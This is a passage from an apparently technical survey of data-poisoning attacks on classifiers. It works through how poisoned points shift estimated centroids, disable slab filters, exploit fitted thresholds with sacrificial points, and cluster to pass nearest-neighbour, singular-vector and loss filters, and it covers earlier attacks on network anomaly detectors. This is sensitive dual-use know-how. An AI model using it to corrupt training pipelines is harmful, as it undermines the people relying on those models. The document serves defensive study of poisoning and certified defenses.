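An oracle filter uses the true centroids, so the poison on IMDB could not have moved it. The attack succeeded because the region around those centroids was large enough to hold damaging reviews, and a more accurate estimate of the centroids would not help against it. On MNIST-1-7, by contrast, the certificate with exact centroids limits the error to 7% at 30% poison. If the certificate's assumptions hold, an attacker who exceeds that limit against the same kind of filter with estimated centroids must have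 done so by influencing the filter.

Steinhardt and colleagues argue that IMDB is weak because it has many irrelevant features, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart.

A made-up example shows the effect on the sphere. Suppose the two centroids are 4 units apart and clean points vary by about 1 unit in every direction. To keep most clean points, the sphere again needs a radius of about 10 with 100 features, but about 100 with 10,000 features. A model that gives both centroids a margin of 1 needs a weight vector of length at least 0.5. With the sphere alone, the worst feasible point then has a loss of about 5 in the first case and 50 in the second. At ε = 0.03, the poison adds 0.15 to the bound in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The 1.5 alone exceeds the total bound of 1.03 for a model whose weights are all zero.

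The slab can prevent this if the classes are far apart along the line between the centroids. Suppose the centroids are 4 units apart and clean points vary along that line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at the 70th percentile then allows points up to about 1 unit from their centroid, a quarter of the way to the other one. If the standard deviation is 2 and the centroids are only 1 unit apart, the slab extends about 2.1 units and includes the other centroid, so an attacker can put the wrong label on a typical point of the other class and stay inside the slab. The 2017 plots of IMDB show centroids that are poorly separated in this way.

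Koh and colleagues call this account speculation. The number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because Dogfish has more features than training examples and still has a certificate of 10%. Its neural-network features probably separate dogs from fish much better than word counts separate good reviews from bad ones.

One of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017) objected to describing a dataset as resilient or vulnerable. The attack is designed for a specific model, loss function and kind of regularisation, so a different model trained on IMDB might resist it, and a good result for an SVM on MNIST-1-7 does not show that other models would be safe. The reviewer also complained that the paper did not give enough detail about its thresholds and settings for others to reproduce the experiments.

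Another reviewer asked whether a defender who knew the true means could build a better filter by using the covariance, which describes how features vary together. Steinhardt and colleagues list this as a possible extension, along with using a language model to screen text. An oracle filter is perfect only in its centroids, so its shape can still fit the data poorly.

### Measuring separation and room

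Suya and colleagues turned the informal account into three quantities. They used only the score ⟨w,x⟩ that a linear model gives each point, where w is the weight vector of the model, usually the one trained on clean data.

- The projected separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- The projected standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a class. It is the square root of the average of the two class variances, weighted by how common each class is.
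- The projected constraint size is the highest score that any permitted poisoned point can have, minus the lowest.

Suppose the clean classes have average scores of 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the attacker can place points with scores from −20 to 20. The separability is 4 and the constraint size is 40. Doubling all the weights would double all three quantities without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by separability divided by standard deviation (5 here) and separability divided by constraint size (0.1 here). They expect datasets with higher ratios to be harder to poison.

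Their theorem limits the error rate under the best possible attack. For the hinge loss, it states that

error rate ≤ L_clean(θ_c) + ε · (1 + constraint size)

where θ_c is the model trained on clean data. The argument is the one behind U(θ), applied to θ_c. No permitted point can have a loss above 1 plus the constraint size under θ_c, provided that the boundary of θ_c passes through the permitted region.

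Only the constraint size appears in the formula. Separability and standard deviation matter indirectly, because well-separated classes with little variation usually have a low clean loss. As with any certificate, a large bound does not show that a harmful attack exists.

For this theorem, Suya and colleagues assume that the application or the defence fixes the permitted region in advance, so the poison cannot change it. The theorem covers a sphere and slab filter with the true centroids, but not one that the attacker can move. Most of their experiments use no filter. For the digits, the permitted region contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For Dogfish and Enron, each feature can take any value between its minimum and maximum in the clean training and test data.

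### How well the measures predict damage

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs at 3% poison and recorded the largest increase in error any of them caused. In the table, Adult uses census records to predict income, and Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separability ÷ standard deviation | Separability ÷ constraint size |
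|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so Suya and colleagues took the increase for that dataset from Koh and colleagues, who used a filter. The damage would probably be greater without one.

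The two ratios separate the robust datasets from the vulnerable ones, while clean error does not. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error in the table but the largest increase. Neither ratio ranks the datasets exactly by vulnerability. IMDB has by far the lowest ratio of separability to constraint size, but Enron has a larger increase.

Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test points that the clean model classifies correctly, which they argue are the relevant ones for measuring new errors. With all test points included, Adult's first ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. Leaving out misclassified points makes any dataset look better separated, and the effect is largest where the clean error is high. For the other datasets, leaving them out makes little difference.

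On Dogfish, 3% poison raised the test error to 31.8%, while the error on the clean training images was only 6.5%. Step (i) assumes there is no such gap. The attacker could see the test images, and with so few examples and so many features, the attack overfitted to them, so Suya and colleagues used both training and test data to estimate the increase. The attack faced no filter, so its result does not contradict the 4% maximum in the 2017 experiments.

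Adding sphere and slab filters reduced the damage on all three datasets that Suya and colleagues tried. On Dogfish, 3% poison raised the error by 4.3 points with the filters, compared with 8.7 without them. On MNIST 1–7, they used 10% poison because 3% did so little, and the filters reduced the increase in error from 7.7 points to 1.0. In both cases, the ratio of constraint size to separability fell by about half, while the ratio of separability to standard deviation stayed the same. Even without poison, the filters raised the error on MNIST 1–7 from 1.2% to 2.4%, an effect that step (iii) leaves out of the certificate.

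With the filters in place, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same ratio of separability to constraint size, 0.11 and 0.12, but 3% poison still raised the error on Enron by 25.6 points, about six times the increase on Dogfish. Restricting where poisoned points could lie was not enough on Enron, probably because its classes overlap so much that a small shift of the boundary misclassifies many emails.

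The theorem cannot predict the size of these increases. Suya and colleagues also searched for the model that gives the lowest upper bound, as the 2017 method does. With 3% poison and no filter, the bound was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The 2017 certificates of 7% and 10% are much lower than these bounds, despite ten times as much poison. The regularisation differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the oracle filter.

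Suya and colleagues say that their results show correlation, not causation. However, in one experiment on MNIST 1–7, they changed only the limit on the attacker's pixel values, raising it from 1 to 10. No real image has values above 1, but the clean data, the clean model and the ratio of separability to standard deviation all stayed the same. There was also no filter that the attacker could shift. As the limit rose, the ratio of separability to constraint size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the increase in error at 3% poison grew from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

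## Filters whose centres are estimated from the poisoned data

A defender who does not know the true centroids has to estimate them from the received points, including the poison. The attacker can then use the poison both to corrupt the model and to move the filter, so that more harmful points get through.

Network security researchers studied attacks on detectors themselves for years before 2017. Their detectors monitored live, unlabeled traffic, but measured how unusual a point was in much the same way as the sphere and slab filters do.

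### Earlier attacks on anomaly detectors

One such detector looks for floods of traffic crossing an internet provider's backbone. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on the backbone's links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions capture most of the variation. The detector treats those directions as normal and raises an alarm if a large amount of the current traffic lies outside them.

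*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) shows how an attacker can make such a detector more likely to miss a later denial-of-service attack. While the detector collects its week of training data, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, or chaff, along the route that the flood will take. This increases the variance along that route and shifts PCA's normal directions towards it, so the flood leaves a smaller remainder. On data from Abilene, a US research network, a detector trained on clean traffic missed 4% of simulated attacks. When chaff raised traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%.

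The attacker can also add chaff gradually over several weeks. Before each weekly retraining, the provider removes only the traffic that the detector flagged. Chaff too small to cause an alarm therefore enters the next week's training data, and the retrained detector tolerates slightly more of it. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog attack. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attack had a 50% chance of success after three weeks.

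*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study, found that a better-informed attacker does much more damage. An attacker who could see every link, knew future traffic levels and could add chaff anywhere evaded the detector 38% of the time with 10% extra traffic, and over 90% of the time with 30% extra. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic and used it to find the limits of the method. They also proposed a detector based on medians, which chaff moves much less.

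Another type of detector, closer to the sphere filter, keeps a running centroid of normal traffic and flags any request more than a radius r away. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how fast an attacker can move this centroid towards a malicious request until the detector accepts the request. The attacker's best move is always to send a point on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the current centroid to the malicious request. The detector accepts this point, which shifts the centroid slightly and lets the attacker place the next point slightly further along the line.

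The attacker's progress depends on how the detector handles old data. Suppose the detector computes its initial centroid from n points and the attacker then sends i more.

- If the detector keeps every point forever, the centroid moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it by one radius takes about 1.7n points, and moving it by five takes about 147n. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential cost in 2006.
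- If the detector keeps only n points and drops an old one for each arrival, the centroid moves about i/n radii. Five radii then take only 5n points.

A detector has to discard old data to keep up with legitimate changes in traffic, but discarding data makes it much easier to poison. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to each new arrival, which keeps the stored points diverse. This did not help, and in high dimensions the attack became even faster than under the simpler rules.

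In these calculations the attacker sends all the new traffic. If honest traffic keeps arriving and the attacker controls only a fraction ν of the total, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. At ν = 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii. Honest points pull the centroid back more strongly the further it moves, and at the limit this pull cancels the attacker's push.

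Kloft and Laskov tested the limit on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. For the detector to accept an exploit, the centroid had to move between 0.058 and 0.179 radii, so the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

The limit assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. A sphere that has moved will reject some of them, so fewer honest points pull it back towards its original position. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the operator stop updating the detector if false alarms become too common. If updates stop once false alarms exceed 0.5% of honest requests, the limit at ν = 5% rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

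### How far poison can move the sphere

In the 2017 setting, the defender receives all the data at once, computes the centroids and then filters. The poisoned points therefore affect the centroids of the filter they have to pass, so the attacker cannot tell whether a point will pass without knowing where the rest of the poison is.

For a sphere with a fixed radius r, the arithmetic is short. Let μ be the clean centroid of a class, and let poison make up a share α of the points in that class. If all of this poison is at x, the defender computes the centroid

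μ̂ = (1 − α)μ + αx

and the distance from the poison to this centroid is

‖x − μ̂‖ = (1 − α)‖x − μ‖

Poison at a distance D from the clean centroid therefore passes if D ≤ r/(1 − α).

Spreading out the poisoned points does not raise this limit. If they all pass, their mean must also lie within r of μ̂, so the centroid can move by at most rα/(1 − α). A passing point can be at most r from the shifted centroid, so its distance from the original centroid is again at most r + rα/(1 − α) = r/(1 − α). The largest centroid shift, rα/(1 − α), has the same form as Kloft and Laskov's limit, with the class share α in place of the traffic share ν.

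The table assumes that the two classes are the same size and that the attacker puts all the poison in one of them.

| Poison fraction ε | Class share α | Largest shift of the centroid | Furthest poison that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7% | 0.06r | 1.06r |
| 5% | 9.1% | 0.1r | 1.1r |
| 10% | 16.7% | 0.2r | 1.2r |
| 30% | 37.5% | 0.6r | 1.6r |

Small classes are more vulnerable. If only a tenth of the clean points are positive and all the poison is labelled positive, ε = 3% gives α = 23%, and poison can lie up to 1.3r from the clean centroid.

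A large shift also undermines step (iii), the assumption that the defender trains on every clean point. Suppose again that clean points vary by 1 unit in each of 100 directions. A correctly centred sphere of radius 10.3 keeps about 70% of them. At ε = 30% the attacker can shift the centre by 6.2 units, which leaves only about 5% of the clean points in that class inside the sphere. The model would learn that class almost entirely from poison, but the 2017 calculation still counts all the clean points as training data. At ε = 3% the shift is only 0.6 units, and the sphere still keeps about 69%.

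### How poison turns the slab

The slab depends on the line between the centroids, so poison can change both the slab's position and its direction. For example, suppose the data has two features, the classes are equally large, and the clean centroids are (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class. Suppose also that ε is 30% and the attacker labels all the poison positive and puts it at (−2, √7), or about (−2, 2.65).

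With the true centroids, this point has a slab score of |(−3)·2| = 6. The negative centroid itself, given a positive label, would score only 4, so any sensible threshold excludes the poison. But a defender who averages the received points gets the positive centroid

0.625 · (1, 0) + 0.375 · (−2, √7) ≈ (−0.125, 0.992)

The difference between the two centroids is now (0.875, 0.992) instead of (2, 0), so the line between them has turned by about 49 degrees. The poison differs from its new centroid by (−1.875, 1.654), and its slab score is

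|(−1.875)(0.875) + (1.654)(0.992)| = 0

The poison passes the slab filter at any threshold. It is 4 units from the clean centroid but only 2.5 from the shifted one, so a sphere filter of radius 2.5 centred on the shifted centroid also lets it through.

This poison can substantially increase the model's error on clean points. Suppose the clean points' second feature is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the first feature classifies all of them correctly. If the defender keeps all the clean points and trains without regularisation, the learned weights are about (2.9, 2.6), and the model misclassifies about 13% of the clean points.

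The general formula shows why the two parts of the score can cancel. Let v be the step from the clean centroid to the poison, and let d be the difference between the clean centroid of that class and the other centroid. If all the poison is at one location in one class, its score is

(1 − α) · |⟨v, d⟩ + α‖v‖²|

The first term inside the bars is negative for poison that lies towards the other class. The second term is positive and grows with the square of the distance. In the example, the two terms are −6 and +6.

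With less poison, the attacker has to place it further out to get the same cancellation. At ε = 3%, poison with a first coordinate of −2 needs a second coordinate of √97, or about 9.8. That puts it about 9.7 units from the shifted centroid, so it passes only if the sphere's radius is at least that large. The sphere therefore protects the slab when there is little poison, because it keeps the poison too close to the centroid to turn the line very far.

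The attacker can also disable the slab filter. At ε = 30%, poison at (−4.33, 0) moves the positive centroid exactly onto the negative one, so every point has a slab score of zero and a fixed threshold removes nothing. This requires a sphere radius of at least 3.33, or 33.3 at ε = 3%. Moving the centroids closer together also helps the attacker, because the slab score is multiplied by the distance between them. In the rotation example that distance falls from 2 to 1.32, so the same threshold lets points lie about 1.5 times as far from their class centroid along the line between the centroids.

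### Why the one-point argument fails

Putting all the poison at the single worst feasible point is guaranteed to be the best attack on a given model only if the filter is fixed. When the filter's centroids are estimated from the poisoned data, an attacker may use some poisoned points only to move a centroid.

Steinhardt and colleagues could still let the attacker move second, because the resulting inequality holds for any set of permitted attacks. They also stopped tracking individual points and described the poison by a probability distribution π, which gives the share of poison at each location. The upper bound becomes

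Ũ(θ) = L_clean(θ) + ε · max over π of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E_π is the average over the poison. The maximum covers only those distributions whose locations all lie inside the feasible set that π itself produces.

Proposition 1 does not carry over to filters with estimated centroids. Its candidate attack gathers the worst point from every round, and such a collection always passes a fixed filter but may not pass one whose centroids are estimated. Suppose that ε is 30%, and that one attack puts all its poison 1.6r to the right of the clean positive centroid while another puts all of it 1.6r to the left. Both attacks pass a sphere of radius r, because each shifts the sphere towards its own points. An attack that uses half of each leaves the centroid where it was, so the filter deletes every poisoned point.

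The set of feasible attacks is not convex, since a mixture of two feasible attacks may be infeasible. The duality argument requires convexity to guarantee that the attack's loss is close to the upper bound. Without convexity, the gap may be large, and a defender then cannot tell whether the bound is too high or the attack too weak.

### Four locations and a small matrix

The maximum in Ũ(θ) is hard to compute in general, but Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to compute it for SVMs with the sphere and slab filters. They first showed that the attacker needs to place poisoned points at no more than four locations.

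The reason is that poisoned points can be merged without changing the filter or the total loss. For any feasible attack and a fixed model θ, we can sort the poisoned points into four groups, by label and by whether their hinge loss under θ is positive, and move each point to the average position of its group. This leaves the class centroids unchanged, and therefore the filter too. The merged points still pass the filter because the average of points inside both the sphere and the slab also lies inside both. The total loss stays the same because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive and zero elsewhere.

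Two of the four locations have zero loss under θ. Poison there does not directly add to the maximum, but it can shift the centroids so that the harmful poison passes the filter.

Merging does not work for word counts, because averaging two lists of whole numbers can produce fractions. Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method only to MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish.

The attacker can search over a 7 × 7 matrix of inner products instead of the attack points' individual features, which number 3,136 for four MNIST-1-7 images and 8,192 for four Dogfish points. This works because each distance, slab score and loss depends only on inner products between seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centroids and θ. For example, the squared distance from an attack point to a shifted centroid expands into a sum of such products. The matrix is symmetric, so it has 28 separate entries, and the clean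 data and the model already determine six of them.

The matrix can come from real vectors only if it is positive semidefinite, which means that no combination of the seven vectors has a negative squared length. If the data have at least seven features, any positive semidefinite matrix whose six known entries are correct corresponds to actual attack points.

If the share of poison at each location is fixed, the loss and all the filter's conditions are linear in the entries of the matrix. Maximising the loss is then a semidefinite program (maximising a linear quantity over positive semidefinite matrices under linear conditions), which standard software solves efficiently. The solution gives the locations where the attacker should put the four groups.

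The shares multiply the inner products, so the problem stops being linear if the shares can vary too. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore chose the shares at random, solved the semidefinite program for each choice, and kept the solution with the highest loss.

This sampling can make the computed upper bound too low. Ũ(θ) requires the highest loss over all possible shares, and a search that tries only some of them can miss it. If the highest value is 0.9 but the highest one sampled is 0.7, the computed bound is 0.7, even though losses up to 0.9 have not been ruled out. Stopping Algorithm 1 early does not cause this problem, because U(θ) is a valid bound at every θ.

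The bound for data-dependent filters is therefore an estimate, even apart from the difference between training and test loss. It may be a good one, since the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. A rigorous certificate would also need a limit on how much the loss can rise between the sampled choices.

The attacks do not have this weakness. In each round, Steinhardt and colleagues drew εn points from the distribution they had found, and they kept the most damaging set. Anyone can check such an attack by filtering the mixture of clean and poisoned data, training a model on what remains and measuring its error.

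### What the attacks did to the image datasets

At 30% poison, the attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With true centroids, the certified limits had been 7% and 10%. The poisoned MNIST-1-7 model was not much better than random guessing, which has an error of 50% on two equally common classes.

The two experiments differed only in the source of the centroids. Koh and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the centroids having moved far enough to make the slab ineffective, and add that the sphere is harder to disturb. This fits the arithmetic above, where 30% poison extends the reach of the sphere by 60% but can cancel the slab altogether.

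MNIST-1-7 remained safe when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data. Describing the 2017 results, Koh and colleagues go further and say that, at 3% or less, no attack can significantly raise the error on either image dataset if the defender uses both filters. "No attack" is slightly too strong because of the random sampling, but an attacker can shift the centres only slightly at these levels, which supports their conclusion. Koh and colleagues consider 30% poison less realistic. With 3% poison on Enron, they found that an attacker gained only a few percentage points by following the moving filter.

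Another limitation of the 40% figure is that these attacks, like the attack on the oracle filter, ignore the limits on pixel values. The semidefinite program cannot enforce those limits because a matrix of inner products contains no information about individual pixels. A defender who also rejected impossible pixel values might delete some or all of the poison, and an attack made of valid images might do less damage.

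For Dogfish, the features can take any value, so no such check exists. An attacker would still have to find or create photographs that make the Inception network produce the required features, and Steinhardt and colleagues did not attempt this.

### Thresholds fitted to poisoned data

So far the radius r and the slab threshold s have been constants, as they are in the appendix where Steinhardt and colleagues derive their method, although the centroids move. A defender with no clean data has to choose the thresholds from the received points too, for example by deleting the highest-scoring fraction p of each class. Koh and colleagues do this with p = 5%.

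The attacker can also exploit this rule by making some of the poison sacrificial, with scores so extreme that the filter is certain to delete it. Each sacrificial point uses up a deletion that would otherwise have removed a clean point, so the cut-off moves outwards and the rest of the poison can have more extreme scores without being deleted.

The size of the effect follows from counting. Suppose the centroids stay where they are and a class contains N received points, of which αN are poison. The filter deletes pN points. If σN of these are sacrificial and the rest of the poison passes, the other (p − σ)N deletions fall on clean points. There are (1 − α)N clean points in total, so the share of them inside the cut-off is

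1 − (p − σ)/(1 − α)

With no sacrificial poison, the share of clean points kept is 1 − p/(1 − α). The filter is then a little stricter on clean points than the defender intended, because it deletes only clean points. As σ approaches α, the share rises to (1 − p)/(1 − α). An attacker who sacrifices nearly all the poison can therefore push the cut-off out to that quantile of the clean scores, but has only a few poisoned points left to exploit it.

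The next table again assumes equal classes and puts all the poison in one of them.

| Poison fraction ε | Fraction deleted p | Clean points inside the cut-off, no sacrifice | Clean points inside the cut-off, nearly all sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| 3% | 5% | 94.7% | No limit on the cut-off |
| 3% | 30% | 68.2% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 52.0% | No limit on the cut-off |

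The limit disappears once α is larger than p, because the attacker can then use up every deletion on sacrificial points and still have poison left over. The remaining poison can lie at any distance, provided the sacrificial points are further out. The attacker can also keep the centroid from moving by balancing the poison on opposite sides of it.

If Dogfish's two classes are equally large, an attacker with ε = 3% can add 54 points to a class with 900 clean ones. A filter with p = 5% then deletes about 48 of the 954. If all 48 are sacrificial, six poisoned points survive with no limit on their distance. In the earlier one-dimensional example, six points outweigh 1,800 clean ones once they are on the wrong side of the boundary and more than 300 times as far from it. Stronger regularisation would raise this distance but would not restore the cut-off.

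A defender can reduce the risk by deleting a larger fraction of each class, but this also removes more clean data. Limiting the feature values also helps, because it stops the attacker from making points arbitrarily extreme. On MNIST-1-7, requiring pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 limits both the sacrificial points and the poison they help get past the filter.

Koh and colleagues did not test such attacks. Their optimisation requires every poisoned point to pass the filter, and it usually divides the poison between the classes. If the classes are the same size and the poison is split evenly, ε = 3% makes poison 2.9% of each class, which is below their p of 5%.

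Points that the filter deletes can also move the centroids. Koh and colleagues argue that one very distant point cannot shift a centroid arbitrarily, because the sphere filter would remove that point. This is true if the defender recomputes the centroids after removing it. But in the procedure they describe, the defender fits the filter once, to all the received data, so the distant point has already moved the centroid before the filter removes it.

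Suppose a class has 1,000 clean points with a standard deviation of 1 unit in each of 100 directions, and the defender deletes the 5% of points furthest from the centroid. On clean data, the filter's radius would be about 11. One added point at a distance of 100,000 moves the centroid by about 100 units. Nearly all the clean points are now roughly 100 units from the centroid, so the radius grows to about 102. The filter deletes the distant point but accepts poison on the far side of the new centroid, 200 units from the clean data. If the defender then recomputed the centroid and filtered again, leaving out only the distant point, the sphere would be almost the same as on clean data.

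## Clustered poison and filters that compare points with each other

At 3% poison, an attacker can move a class centroid only slightly, so the sphere and slab filters stay close to where clean data would put them. Other outlier filters don't use a centroid and instead accept a point if it lies near other points or fits a pattern in the whole dataset. Because the defender fits these filters to the poisoned data, enough poisoned points in one place can count as each other's neighbours or create the pattern that the filter checks for.

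Koh and colleagues tested three such filters alongside the sphere and the slab. They used concentrated attacks to get past them, putting the poison at a few distinct locations. As before, the defender deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by its distance to the kth nearest other point in the received data. Koh and colleagues set k to 5. An isolated point gets a high score because even its closest neighbours are far away.

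Suppose a class has 100 clean points on a line, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9, and ignore the other class. A point in the middle has a score of 0.3, and the two end points have the highest score, 0.5. The attacker adds poison at 50.

- A single poisoned point has a score of 40.5, and the filter deletes it.
- If there are five copies, each has four neighbours at distance zero, but its fifth neighbour is the clean point at 9.9. All five copies score 40.1. The filter deletes five of the 105 points, so it removes exactly the poison.
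- If there are six copies, each has five neighbours at distance zero. Their score of 0 is the lowest in the class, and the filter deletes five clean points instead.

Six copies are enough, regardless of the amount of clean data. On Enron, six emails are 0.15% of the clean data, and an attacker with a budget of 124 emails could make 20 such clusters. The 2018 version of the paper by Koh and colleagues gives the required cluster size as k, which is correct if the software counts each point as its own nearest neighbour.

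A defender could raise k to at least the size of the largest cluster the attacker can insert. With k = 124, each of 124 identical emails would have its 124th-nearest neighbour outside the cluster. But the filter would also give high scores to small groups of unusual legitimate emails, such as the messages of a minor mailing list.

### Distance from the main directions

The singular-vector filter treats each point as an arrow from the origin. It finds the top singular vectors, which are the directions that capture as much as possible of the arrows' total squared length, and keeps just enough of them to leave less than 5% of that total uncaptured. A point's score is the length of the part of its arrow that the kept directions don't capture.

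Suppose 1,000 clean points have an average squared length of 102, made up of 100 along one main direction and 0.2 along each of ten others. The main direction captures 98% of the total, so the filter needs only that direction, and a typical clean point scores about 1.4. The attacker adds ten points, each about 20 units long, in directions where the clean points have no component. These add about 4,000 to the clean points' total squared length of 102,000.

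- If all ten points are in the same place, the main direction leaves 5.7% uncaptured. The filter has to add a second direction, and the one that captures the most is the direction of the poison. All ten points then score zero.
- If the ten points lie in ten directions at right angles to each other, each new direction captures only one of them. The filter adds two directions, which brings the uncaptured share down to 4.9%, and stops. The other eight points still score about 20, and the filter deletes them.

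Eight points in one place would not have been enough, because the main direction alone would have left just under 5% uncaptured. Unlike with the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker needs a larger cluster here as the amount of clean data grows.

### Loss under a model trained on everything

The loss filter trains a model on all the uncleaned data and deletes the points with the highest loss. For a linear classifier, this resembles the slab filter, except that it looks for outliers along a direction learned in training.

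The earlier one-dimensional example shows how poison can make this filter delete clean points instead of poisoned ones. The example has 1,000 clean points at yx = 1 and some poison at yx = −50. With 19 poisoned points, training gives a weight of 1. The clean points have zero loss and the poison has a loss of 51, so the filter deletes all the poison. With 21 poisoned points, training gives a weight of −0.02. The poison then has zero loss and every clean point has a loss of 1.02, so the filter deletes about 51 clean points and keeps all the poison.

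When the data has many features, clustering makes this tipping point easier to reach. The model can fit poison that is all in one place with a single change to its weights, whereas poison that lies in many directions requires a change along each of them, and every change adds to the regularisation penalty. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who relies on clustering alone to pass the loss filter depends partly on luck, because nothing guarantees that the trained model will fit the cluster.

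### Two locations are enough

An attacker can cluster poisoned points without needing more of them if the model is an SVM or logistic regression with two classes, the filter is fixed, and its feasible set is convex within each class. Koh and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, any model an attacker can produce with some number of feasible poisoned points can also be produced with no more poison at only two distinct locations, one in each class.

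The proof depends on how poison enters the training procedure. The gradient of the loss at a point describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. At the trained model θ, the gradients and the regularisation term balance:

λθ + Σ (gradients at clean points) + Σ (gradients at poisoned points) = 0

where λ is the strength of the regularisation. Because of the regularisation, only one model satisfies this equation. The poison appears in it only as a sum, so any other poison with the same sum of gradients at θ leads to the same model.

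For the hinge loss, a point with positive loss has the gradient −yx, and a point classified correctly with a margin greater than 1 has a gradient of zero. Suppose the trained model is θ = (1, 0) and the attacker adds three positive points at (−1, 2), (−2, 0) and (−3, 1). Their gradients add up to (6, −3), and so do the gradients of three copies of their average, (−2, 1). The average is in the feasible set because that set is convex, and it has positive loss, so the same gradient formula applies. The attacker can merge the negative points in the same way. Poison with zero loss cannot shift a fixed filter, so the attacker can leave it out. The attacker therefore needs only two locations against a fixed filter, while a filter fitted to the poisoned data may require four.

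Merging points takes more care in logistic regression, because the gradients are larger at points that the model fits badly. For example, two positive poisoned points with scores of −2 and 0 have gradients of −0.88 and −0.5 times their feature vectors. The merged point has to be a weighted average of the two, with 64% of the weight on the first, and its gradient is −0.78 times its feature vector. To match the original sum, the attacker needs 1.77 copies of the merged point, which is fewer than the original two points. The theorem allows fractional copies, and rounding them matters little when the attacker has dozens of points at each location.

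The theorem also covers other losses that are convex, increasing and twice-differentiable functions of −y⟨θ,x⟩, provided that the ratio of the second derivative to the first never increases. This condition ensures that merging never requires additional poison. For an SVM with more than two classes, the attacker may need more locations, but 90 are enough for ten classes. On the full MNIST dataset of 60,000 digits, 3% poison is 1,800 images, or 20 per location if they are split evenly. This is still far more than the six needed to pass the nearest-neighbour filter.

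Whole-number word counts do not form a convex set, so for text the theorem applies only if the attacker may use fractional counts. The theorem also does not cover the nearest-neighbour filter, which accepts points near any group of clean points but may reject a point midway between two groups. However, a large enough cluster of poisoned points passes this filter wherever the cluster is.

### Refitting the filter to the cluster

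The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, but all the filters that Koh and colleagues tested are fitted to the poisoned data. When the attacker merges the poison into two locations, the filter may change, and the merged points may no longer pass. Koh and colleagues argue informally that refitting tends to make a cluster look more normal, so if the original points passed, the merged ones probably will too.

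For the loss filter, the argument is almost exact if the defender discards no clean points, as Koh and colleagues assume when they design their attacks. The filter's model and the final model are then the same, and merging leaves that model unchanged. The loss at a merged point is no higher than the highest loss among the points it replaces, so the merged point passes the filter if they all did.

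The sphere and slab filters also stay in place, as in the 2017 merging argument, unless the attacker drops zero-loss points or changes the number of copies. There is no comparable argument for the singular-vector filter, so the claim describes only a tendency in that case.

### Deleting duplicates

Koh and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade a defense that deletes repeated points by adding a little random noise to each copy, so that no two are identical but all remain close together.

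How well this works depends on what the defender counts as a duplicate. In one example, clean points vary by 1 unit in each of 100 directions, and the sphere filter has a radius of 11. Two random clean points are about 14 units apart, and the closest pair among 1,000 is about 10 apart. The table shows what happens as the attacker adds more noise.

| Noise in each direction | Typical distance between copies | Furthest the cluster's centre can be from the centroid |
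|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.7 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 4.6 |

The last column assumes that a typical copy must stay inside the sphere. An attacker who adds noise of 0.01 evades a check for exact duplicates and gives up almost none of the available distance. But a defender who deleted points less than 9 units apart would lose hardly any clean data in this example and would force the attacker to give up about a quarter of that distance. In real data, spam campaigns and mailing lists produce many nearly identical but legitimate training examples, which such a rule would also delete.

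On text, random rounding also acts as noise, sometimes too much. In the earlier example of 400 words with a value of 0.1, two independently rounded copies are typically about 8.5 units apart. Koh and colleagues worried that this would scatter the cluster, so they repeated each rounded point two or three times. The repetition makes their attack vulnerable again to the simple countermeasure of keeping only one copy of each email. This would remove at least half of such poison, but none of the five filters they tested does it.

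### Masking in classical statistics

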